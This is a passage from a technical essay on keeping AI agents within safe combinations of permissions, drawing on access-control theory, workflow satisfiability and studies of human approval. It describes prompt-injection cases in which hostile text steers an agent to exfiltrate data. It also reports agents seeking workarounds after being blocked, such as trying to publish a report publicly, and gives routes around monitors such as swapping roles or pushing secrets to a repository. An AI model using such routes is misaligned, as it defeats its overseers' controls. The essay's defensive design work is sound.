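The proof needs an unlimited supply of new subjects, because otherwise the tape would run out. Without commands that create subjects or objects, the grid has a fixed size, and a program can in principle check every state the grid could reach.

Harrison and colleagues proved that this case is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known algorithm solves all of them quickly. A real computer's limit on the number of objects therefore makes the question answerable, but finding the answer can still take a long time.

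Their other decidable case still allows creation but limits each command to one operation, so a command can't create a subject and give it rights in the same step. New subjects all start with no rights, so a single one can represent them all. If a leak is possible, some sequence of bounded length produces it, and a program can try every sequence up to that bound. The restriction is too severe for most real systems, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations.

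Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found and corrected a mistake in the proof for this case, which remains decidable. The original proof ignored deletions, but under the 1976 definition a right counts as leaked when a subject loses it and then regains it, which requires a deletion.

They also proposed a definition that counts a right only if it is absent when a command starts and present when it finishes. The older definition also counts a right that a command adds and then removes. This seems better for agents, because the command may copy data, such as the text of a contract, before it removes the right, and the agent can keep the copy.

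### Predicting role changes

Rules for assigning roles are usually simpler than arbitrary commands. In the standard scheme, an assignment rule specifies who may use it, which roles the recipient must already have or lack, and which role it grants. A revocation rule specifies who may remove a role. The user-role reachability problem is to determine whether a given user could ever get a given role under these rules.

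*Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies*, by Jha, Li and colleagues, gives the example of a bank where nobody may be both a loan officer and a cashier. Alice administers the basic employee role, Adam the loan officer role, and Andy the cashier role. Carl, a cashier, can become a loan officer if Andy removes his cashier role, Alice gives him the basic employee role, and Adam then makes him a loan officer.

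The bank allows such moves but wants at least two administrators to take part, and the analysis confirms that no single administrator can make one alone. To test this, the analyst marks some administrators as trusted, meaning they won't make the change, and checks whether the rest could still make it. For an agent, the same test would show whose approvals are enough to complete the combination.

A question about several roles reduces to a question about one. The analyst adds a new role that only someone with the U, S and X roles can get, then asks whether the agent can reach it. How hard that is depends on what the rules contain:

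| Conditions on assignment | Exclusion rules | Revocation | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must have or lack certain roles | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Must have or lack certain roles | No | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Must have certain roles | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Any of the three combinations above | As above | No | NP-complete |
| Must have certain roles | No | Yes | Linear time |
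| None | Yes | Yes | Polynomial time |

Revocation makes the problem harder because a user can lose roles and regain them. With *n* roles there are 2ⁿ possible sets, and the shortest sequence of role changes that reaches the target may be exponentially long. Without revocation, a user gains each role at most once, so the sequence has at most *n* steps. Finding it can still be hard, but checking a proposed sequence is easy.

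Exclusion rules make the problem as hard as conditions that require a role's absence do, because a policy that uses either one can be rewritten to use the other. If two roles are exclusive, an equivalent policy adds a condition to every rule that grants either role, requiring that the agent lack the other.

The linear-time case has neither. A program can start with the agent's current roles, add every role the assignment rules allow, and repeat until nothing changes. It can ignore revocation, since losing a role never helps the agent qualify for another. For the same reason, swaps make no difference. If the agent can have each of U, S and X at some time, it can have all three at once by never giving any up.

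An administrator who wants to prevent the combination will probably add an exclusion rule, or a condition that the agent must lack some role. Either one can take the policy out of the linear-time case. It can also leave the agent able to gather the combination only by swapping roles, which a check for having all three roles together would not detect. The administrator can fix this by adding a permanent "has had" role for each capability, available to anyone who currently has the capability, and checking for those roles instead.

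The last row of the table covers systems such as Oracle's database, which puts no conditions on role assignment. The fast method for these systems checks single roles. It doesn't extend directly to combinations, because the added role needs a condition.

In *Security Analysis in Role-Based Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara (2004) asked whether two roles would stay mutually exclusive in every reachable state. They found polynomial-time methods for rules that have neither exclusion constraints nor conditions requiring a user not to have a role, and left the analysis of both features as open problems. More general questions, such as whether everyone with a certain permission will always belong to a certain role, were coNP-complete when the rules allowed both assignment and revocation.

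Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues also proved in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* that role reachability is PSPACE-complete. They drew partly on research into AI planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting point to a goal.

These bounds describe the worst case, and ordinary policies can be much easier to analyze. Jha and colleagues removed rules that could never apply or were irrelevant to the question, then ran NuSMV, a tool that searches a system's possible states, on a computer with 512 megabytes of memory. NuSMV couldn't finish within 30 minutes on a full test policy with 100 roles and 250 rules, but it took 0.94 seconds after pruning left 20 rules. A smaller policy with 25 roles took 73 seconds because 57 of its 79 rules remained.

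*Efficient Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control* (Stoller, Yang and colleagues, 2007) gives a theoretical reason for optimism about prediction. For several practical kinds of policy, the difficulty of the analysis comes mainly from one parameter that is often small. When that parameter is fixed, the running time is polynomial in the policy's size.

### The office agent in 64 states

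The office agent's state consists of its held set and its used set. Each can be any of the eight subsets of {U, S, X}, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 states. A search starts from the initial state, applies every rule that fits, records each new state, and stops when no new ones appear.

Suppose the agent always has U, and these rules cover the rest:

1. The user may grant S if the agent doesn't hold X.
2. The user may grant X if the agent doesn't hold S.
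3. S and X can expire at any time.

The agent may use whatever it holds. It can never hold S and X together, so every held set passes a check for the combination. The search still finds a way to use all three:

| Event | Held set | Used set |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {U} | {} |
| The agent reads a web page | {U} | {U} |
| The user grants S | {U, S} | {U} |
| The agent reads a contract | {U, S} | {U, S} |
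| S expires | {U} | {U, S} |
| The user grants X | {U, X} | {U, S} |
| The agent sends a message | {U, X} | {U, S, X} |

The search reaches 24 states, and in three of them the agent has used the whole combination. Without Rule 3, it reaches only 10 states, all safe, because an agent that gains S can never lose it and so never qualifies for X.

Changing the rules for grants is better than making every permission permanent, which gives up least privilege. Let *K* be the held set, *H* the used set and *c* the capability that the user wants to grant. The software refuses the grant if *K* ∪ *H* ∪ {*c*} contains the forbidden combination. When this test replaces the conditions in Rules 1 and 2 and permissions can still expire, the search reaches 14 states, and none of them has the full used set.

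The test works for any number of capabilities and any pattern of expiry, provided that *K* ∪ *H* doesn't contain the combination at the start. Only a grant can enlarge *K* ∪ *H*, and the software tests every grant. Expiry doesn't enlarge it, and neither does using a capability, which was already in *K*. The software needs the monitor's record of what the agent has used. Without this record, it could count everything the agent has ever held as used, but it would then refuse more grants.

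The search can also look only for the dangerous orders, in which a send comes after both kinds of reading. It then only has to record whether the agent has used U and S, so there are 32 states. It looks for any state in which the agent has used both and still holds X, instead of a full used set.

The search remains manageable for larger permission systems. Noyan's system for company agents has 15 permissions, so there are about a billion possible pairs of held and used sets. If only three of the permissions matter to the combination, the search needs to record use for just those three, which reduces the number of pairs to 262,144. For rules this simple, an administrator could write the search separately, even where a policy language such as AWS's Dogwood no longer supports automated analysis.

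The prediction is reliable only if the model includes every way that permissions can change. For example, a search that treated every approval in Claude Code as covering a single command would miss approvals that also switch the session to auto mode.

### When agents can create agents or tools

Agents that can pass text to one another should share a used set. Each agent still has its own held set, so a group of *n* agents has up to 8ⁿ × 8 states. Four agents can have up to 32,768 states, and ten can have up to about 8.6 billion.

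A similar problem arises in role-based access control when users can change one another's administrative powers. Yang, Gofman and colleagues explain in *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control without Separate Administration* that the analysis must then track every user, because one user may promote another who changes the target's roles. They ran an earlier algorithm on a university policy with 150 users, and it failed to finish within six hours on four of eight questions. Their own methods cut the time substantially by ignoring users and rules that couldn't affect the answer.

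If agents can create subagents without limit, there may be infinitely many states to check. The platform has the features the 1976 proof relies on if creating a subagent also gives it rights, and if those rights determine what the subagent and its parent may do next. Even so, the rules of existing platforms may not be complicated enough to imitate a Turing machine. Capping the number of agents makes the search finite, though it may still be slow.

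An agent can also complicate the search by writing a program and adding it to its own tools, which creates a new object. The search remains valid if the program can do only what the agent's existing capabilities allow. But if the program can open a network connection that the agent couldn't, it adds X without any grant, which means a rule was missing from the search.

When prediction is impractical, the system can check each change as it happens. Li and Tripunitara regard the two approaches as complementary. Checks at each change can enforce more complicated conditions with little computation, but the system must control every change. Advance analysis can allow for changes outside the system's control, and the administrator needs to repeat it only before a change that the analysed rules didn't cover.

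Another option is to restrict the permission system until the safety question is easy to answer. Researchers designed several such models after 1976, some with fast algorithms, but *Practical Safety in Flexible Access Control Models* reports that organisations didn't adopt them. It attributes this to complicated restrictions and the difficulty of stating what counts as safe. A rule that authority can only shrink is simple, so it avoids the first problem.

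### What L3M proves

*L3M*, the Amazon system for agents that extend themselves, uses this rule. A person writes the first agent's grant. When an agent creates a child, the software gives the child only the permissions that the parent has and the child's role allows. Its developers wrote the software in Lean so they could state properties of the running code and have Lean check the proofs.

They proved that a child's grant at creation never exceeds its parent's, that the first agent's grant limits those of all its descendants, and that no agent can grant permissions to itself. A parent with {U, S} therefore can't create a child with X and tell it what to send. As in the other designs where authority only shrinks, checking safety only requires checking whether the first grant contains the combination.

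The same limit applies to tools. When an agent starts, the software creates a token for each kind of access in its grant, and any operation that uses the network needs a network token. An agent may write new tools, but they can use only the tokens the agent already has. *L3M* proves that the software creates no token without a matching grant, but relies on the build process to prevent code from forging tokens.

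These guarantees assume that several other things work correctly:

- Lean's proof checker and compiler
- six small C files that make system calls
- the Linux kernel and a few standard programs, including Git
- the model provider's interface and a fixed list of certificate authorities
- the person who writes the first grant and answers approval requests
- the settings and the record of grants, which ordinary agents can't edit

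The developers state that there is "no session-wide safety theorem". Their proofs cover individual checks, and they argue only informally that these checks protect the whole system. Sistla and colleagues' proofs about Tether cover any number of steps, but only for one test policy.

L3M also allows the combination itself, so a person can give one agent both private source code and access to any website. It does enforce a narrower rule for work in containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. A step that can read private source and all later steps in the same plan have no network access. This is stricter than the office agent's rule because it applies even if the agent has read nothing untrusted. But it covers only one plan, so an agent with separate network access could still send out what the plan produced.

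An agent can also send out a secret key without direct network access. If it can read the key and its grant lets it push to a remote code repository, it can copy the key into a file and push the file there. Anyone who checks the first grant for the forbidden combination therefore has to count push access as permission to send data out.

A person can also widen an agent's grant later, and the proofs don't rule this out. If the first grant was {U, S} and someone adds X to a child while both agents are working, the group then has all three capabilities. The software could apply the *K* ∪ *H* ∪ {*c*} test at that point, with *K* and *H* covering every agent that can exchange text with the child.

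## Can the task still be finished under the restriction?

A monitor can apply its rule correctly at every step and still leave an agent unable to finish a task that the agent could have finished another way. An early action that the rule allows may block a later one that the task needs. A monitor can avoid this by checking what the task still requires before allowing an action. Tasks that need the whole forbidden combination can be finished only if someone permits an exception, which brings back part of the risk.

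Suppose a user asks the office agent to send the auditor a figure from a contract. The task needs only S (read private data) and X (send externally). The auditor's address is in the firm's own address book, but the agent looks it up on the web, which exercises U (read untrusted content). The basic monitor, which denies any request that would complete the combination, then decides as follows:

| Request | Purpose | Used set before | Decision |
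|---|---|---|---|
| U | Find the auditor's address | {} | Allow |
| S | Read the figure in the contract | {U} | Allow |
| X | Send the figure | {U, S} | Deny |

The looser monitor, which denies only sends that follow both U and S, gives the same result. Either monitor would have let the agent finish if it had used the address book.

Businesses face this conflict too. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) says that when a policy prevents a workflow from finishing, an administrator can either grant someone an extra permission, which breaks the policy, or cancel the work. Both outcomes are bad, so it is better to keep the workflow from getting stuck.

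Dead ends are a security problem as well as an inconvenience, because an agent may look for a way around them. Anthropic reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several permission requests, then watched the agent continue by another approach and couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary.

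### Enough analysts for every company

Under Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall policy, an analyst may read about only one company in each group of competitors. By their staffing theorem, the smallest number of analysts who can together read every file is the number of companies in the largest group.

To see why, suppose a group has *L* companies and all *N* analysts have chosen the first. Nobody can open the files of the other *L* − 1. To cover them, *L* − 1 analysts would have to choose differently, and at least one would have to stay with the first. So *N* must be at least *L*.

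Having that many analysts isn't enough if they choose badly. Brewer and Nash imagine five analysts who each cover a different car maker but have all chosen Oil Company A. The policy allowed every choice, but now none of them may open Oil Company B's files, so the firm has to hire a sixth analyst.

A monitor could prevent this by tracking, for each group, the number of companies nobody has chosen and the number of analysts who haven't yet chosen in that group. It would refuse any choice that left fewer such analysts than companies. The fifth analyst would then have to take Oil Company B. This rule removes some of the free choice that Brewer and Nash considered essential to the policy.

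### The workflow satisfiability problem

More generally, we can ask whether any assignment of people to steps would complete a task without breaking a rule. Wang and Li (2007), in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, study this as the workflow satisfiability problem. It has three inputs:

- the steps of the task, some of which must come before others
- the users who may perform each step
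- constraints, such as a rule that two steps need different users

A plan assigns one user to each step. It is valid if every user may perform their steps and the plan meets every constraint.

Wang and Li give the example of a university grant proposal. A faculty member prepares it, an account clerk adds the budget, a regulation expert and an account manager review it, and the same account manager submits it. These must be four different people, and neither reviewer may have a conflict of interest with the applicant. If the only account manager is married to the applicant, the university can't submit the proposal, even though someone has the right role for every step.

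Wang and Li proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. It is hard even if every constraint only requires two steps to have different users. Their proof uses graph colouring, the problem of deciding whether a limited number of colours is enough to colour a set of dots so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. The dots become steps, the colours become users, and each line becomes a pair of steps that need different users. Wang and Li point out that the resulting workflows have far more steps than users, which is rare in practice.

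Trying every assignment of *n* users to *k* steps takes *n*<sup>*k*</sup> attempts, which is 10<sup>20</sup> for 100 users and 10 steps. *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Crampton, Gutin and Yeo, 2012) gives a method whose running time is roughly 2<sup>*k*</sup>(*c* + *n*²), where *c* is the number of constraints. The method lists all 2<sup>*k*</sup> sets of steps, marks the sets each user could perform alone, and looks for a way to divide the task into marked sets. For 100 users and 10 steps, this takes about 10 million operations, ignoring smaller factors.

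The method handles rules that forbid any one user from performing every step in a given set, which includes the office agent's rule. *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (2015) extends such methods to rules about groups of users. For example, a rule could require that two steps go to models from different developers.

### Dividing a task among contexts

For agents, the "users" can be isolated context windows. If a policy forbids certain pairs of capabilities in any one context, the task can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each step and a line between any two steps that would together exercise a forbidden pair. If a single step exercises a forbidden pair by itself, no division of the task works. Otherwise, a division obeys the policy exactly when no line joins two steps in the same context. This is graph colouring again, with contexts as the colours.

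Take a firm that deals with two competing suppliers, A and B. No context may read both suppliers' contracts, read a contract and a web page, or read one supplier's contract and write to the other. The task has five steps:

| Step | Steps that need a different context |
|---|---|
| 1. Read A's contract | 2, 4, 5 |
| 2. Read B's contract | 1, 3, 5 |
| 3. Tell A the new delivery address | 2 |
| 4. Tell B the new delivery address | 1 |
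| 5. Read reviews of both on the web | 1, 2 |

Steps 1, 2 and 5 all conflict with one another, so the task needs at least three contexts. Three are enough, because one can handle supplier A (steps 1 and 3), another supplier B (steps 2 and 4), and the third the web (step 5).

The office agent's own rule is easier to satisfy because it forbids only the full set of three capabilities. Every step that needs at most two of them can run in one of three contexts, which have {U, S}, {S, X} and {U, X}.

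### Avoiding dead ends while the task runs

A valid division may exist and the agents may still miss it. Suppose the five-step task has three contexts, P, Q and R, and they start like this:

1. P tells supplier A the new address.
2. Q tells supplier B the new address.
3. P reads the reviews on the web.
4. R reads B's contract.

The policy allows all four actions, but no context can now read A's contract, because P has read the web, Q has written to B, and R has read B's contract. If Q, rather than R, had read B's contract, R could still read A's.

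Basin, Burri and Karjoth (2012), in *Obstruction-Free Authorization Enforcement*, define an obstruction as a state where the workflow allows a task to come next but nobody can perform it without breaking the policy. In their simplest example, a first task leads to either a second or a third. User A may do all three tasks, user B may do only the first, and different people must do the first and second. If A does the first task, nobody can do the second. The work could still finish through the third task, but they count this as an obstruction because the business has lost an option. They prevent it with a stricter monitor that reserves the first task for B.

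Crampton and colleagues describe a general way to find such restrictions. Before each step, the system keeps the assignments for finished steps fixed, adds the proposed assignment, and solves the satisfiability problem for the remaining steps. It allows the step only if a valid plan remains. If a valid plan exists at the start, one still exists after every allowed step. In *Automated Synthesis of Run-time Monitors to Enforce Authorization Policies in Business Processes*, Bertolissi, dos Santos and Ranise (2015) generate monitors that guarantee completion. Their technique scales to workflows with several hundred tasks.

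Basin and colleagues proved that deciding whether an obstruction-free monitor exists is NP-hard, but they also give a quick test. For workflows whose constraints only separate steps, such a monitor exists if every step has more permitted users than the largest number of conflicts on any step. In the supplier task, no step conflicts with more than three others, so with four contexts, at least one is always free for the next step, whatever the agents did earlier.

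Permissions that change during the task complicate this. *Dynamic Enforcement of Abstract Separation of Duty Constraints* (Basin, Burri and Karjoth, 2011) models role changes. In its hospital example, a user is not allowed to perform a privacy check until someone gives him the role of privacy advocate partway through the work. Granting a role can therefore provide a new way to finish a task, but revoking one can remove the only way left. Wang and Li studied whether a workflow can still be completed when up to *t* users are absent, a problem that is PSPACE-complete if users can become absent while the work is under way. An agent's temporary permissions raise the same problem, because a plan that depends on S fails if S expires before the agent opens the contract.

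The office agent's monitor can look ahead with a simple test. Let *H* be the set of capabilities the agent has already used, *R* the capabilities in the current request, and *N* the capabilities that the rest of the task needs. The monitor denies the request if *H* ∪ *R* ∪ *N* contains the forbidden combination. In the auditor example, *N* starts as {S, X}, so the monitor denies the web search and the agent has to use the address book. If the task needs all three capabilities, the test fails before the agent does anything, and the software can tell the user immediately.

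Something has to predict *N* before the agent reads any untrusted text. Noyan's classifier makes a similar prediction from the user's request. If the prediction is wrong, the monitor may block a harmless action or miss a dead end, but it still won't allow the forbidden combination, because it also checks *H* ∪ *R*. Prediction is harder for agents than for business software because most agents have no fixed list of steps.

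It is hard to measure how often restrictions prevent completion. Tether's false-alarm rates come from recorded runs, so they can't show whether the agent would have found another permitted way to finish the task. According to Anthropic, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed after auto mode blocks an action. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

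Software can start a new context for every step, so agents rarely run out of contexts the way a firm can run out of analysts. The greater difficulty is that one step often needs the results of another. For example, an agent answering a supplier's offer has to combine the offer with the contract and send a reply. Separate contexts no longer satisfy the rule once one passes its text to another.

### Approval by a person

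Meta's Rule of Two allows an agent to have all three restricted properties in one session with human approval. However, Meta warns that users may confirm a warning blindly, and that approval may be disruptive or ineffective for agents that run in the background.

There is now good evidence that people often approve permission prompts without reading them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful.

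Prompts also leave out the information that matters most. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note make the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look acceptable, but none of them shows that the file contains raw invoice rows.

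The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, each of whom judged six harmless requests and six that broke the user's instructions:

| Prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
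| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary's advantage over the log could be due to chance. Even with the summary, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, but unsafe requests are much rarer in ordinary use, so people are likely to be less alert.

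Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. When it blocked actions by itself, the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed slightly fewer harmless tasks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found similar problems in 290 incident reports about agents and file systems. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script.

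Asking users to write rules in advance may not help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed actions as they arose approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions that prompts showed them, while those who had written their own policies approved 66.8%. The policies also determined which actions reached a prompt, so the difference doesn't prove that writing a policy made people less careful.

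Another approach, described in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), is to ask the user to approve the whole plan once instead of prompting at each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. If the user approves the plan before the agent reads any outside text, hostile instructions in that text can't have influenced the plan. But if the plan ends with "reply to the supplier", the user approves it without knowing what the reply will contain.

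For the office agent, an approval should therefore cover one exact message and recipient, and shouldn't restore X for the rest of the session. The prompt should show which private files and outside pages the agent has read. Asking only when a send would complete the forbidden combination also produces fewer prompts than asking about every command. But the 17% that Anthropic's testers caught early in their sessions is too low for approval to be the only protection for valuable secrets.

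### Sanitized data

Brewer and Nash made an exception for sanitized information, which every analyst may read. An analyst who has read Oil Company A's files can't open Oil Company B's, but can still compare A with disguised industry figures.

The office agent could use the same exception to avoid S. Software outside the agent could read the firm's contracts and give the agent only an average price. The agent could then read suppliers' websites and write to the suppliers without any individual contract in its context.

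Revealing an average can let someone work out the original data. Suppose two suppliers' prices average £110. If the agent reveals this to the supplier that charges £100, that supplier can calculate that its competitor charges £120. An average of 50 contracts would reveal much less.

### A narrow result for a fresh context

The remaining option is to let one context read the untrusted text and pass a small answer of a fixed type, such as the price in a supplier's offer, to a fresh context that has S and X. Strict labeling would still mark the price as untrusted, so the policy has to explicitly exempt values of this type.

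*Trident* (2026) uses this design. One model, the Data-LLM, reads all the untrusted data, has no tools and keeps no memory between calls. A separate planner sends it queries, and each response must fit a format the system set before the call. The planner can refer to a piece of text by a handle, such as a reference number, without reading it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) applies a similar design to an agent that operates a computer screen. Software masks the untrusted parts of the screen and blocks clicks inside them. A quarantined model responds to queries about the masked parts with typed values, which the main model receives only as redacted variables.

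A hostile page can't pass the second context an instruction to forward the contract, but it can still supply a false price, which may lead the firm to accept a bad offer. The page's influence also grows with the number of answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers have about a million possible combinations, and the attacker may be able to choose among them. *Trident* therefore has its monitor limit this influence with a budget.

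Narrow formats also make agents less useful, because designers can't always predict what a task will need from a long document. *Twin Agent* (2026) reports that systems that separate privileges in this way often lose much of their usefulness. It proposes a more flexible channel, where an exploring agent reads the untrusted text and passes on only the information a safe agent still needs for its next decision. This flexibility probably also makes it easier for hostile text to influence the safe agent.

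The same technique can protect the contract. A context with S could send the context that writes to the supplier only a yes or no on whether a proposed price is acceptable. One answer reveals little, but the supplier can keep proposing prices. If the firm's highest acceptable price is a whole number of pounds from £1 to £1,024, ten well-chosen proposals are enough to find it. The software therefore has to limit the total number of answers across the whole negotiation, even if new contexts join it.
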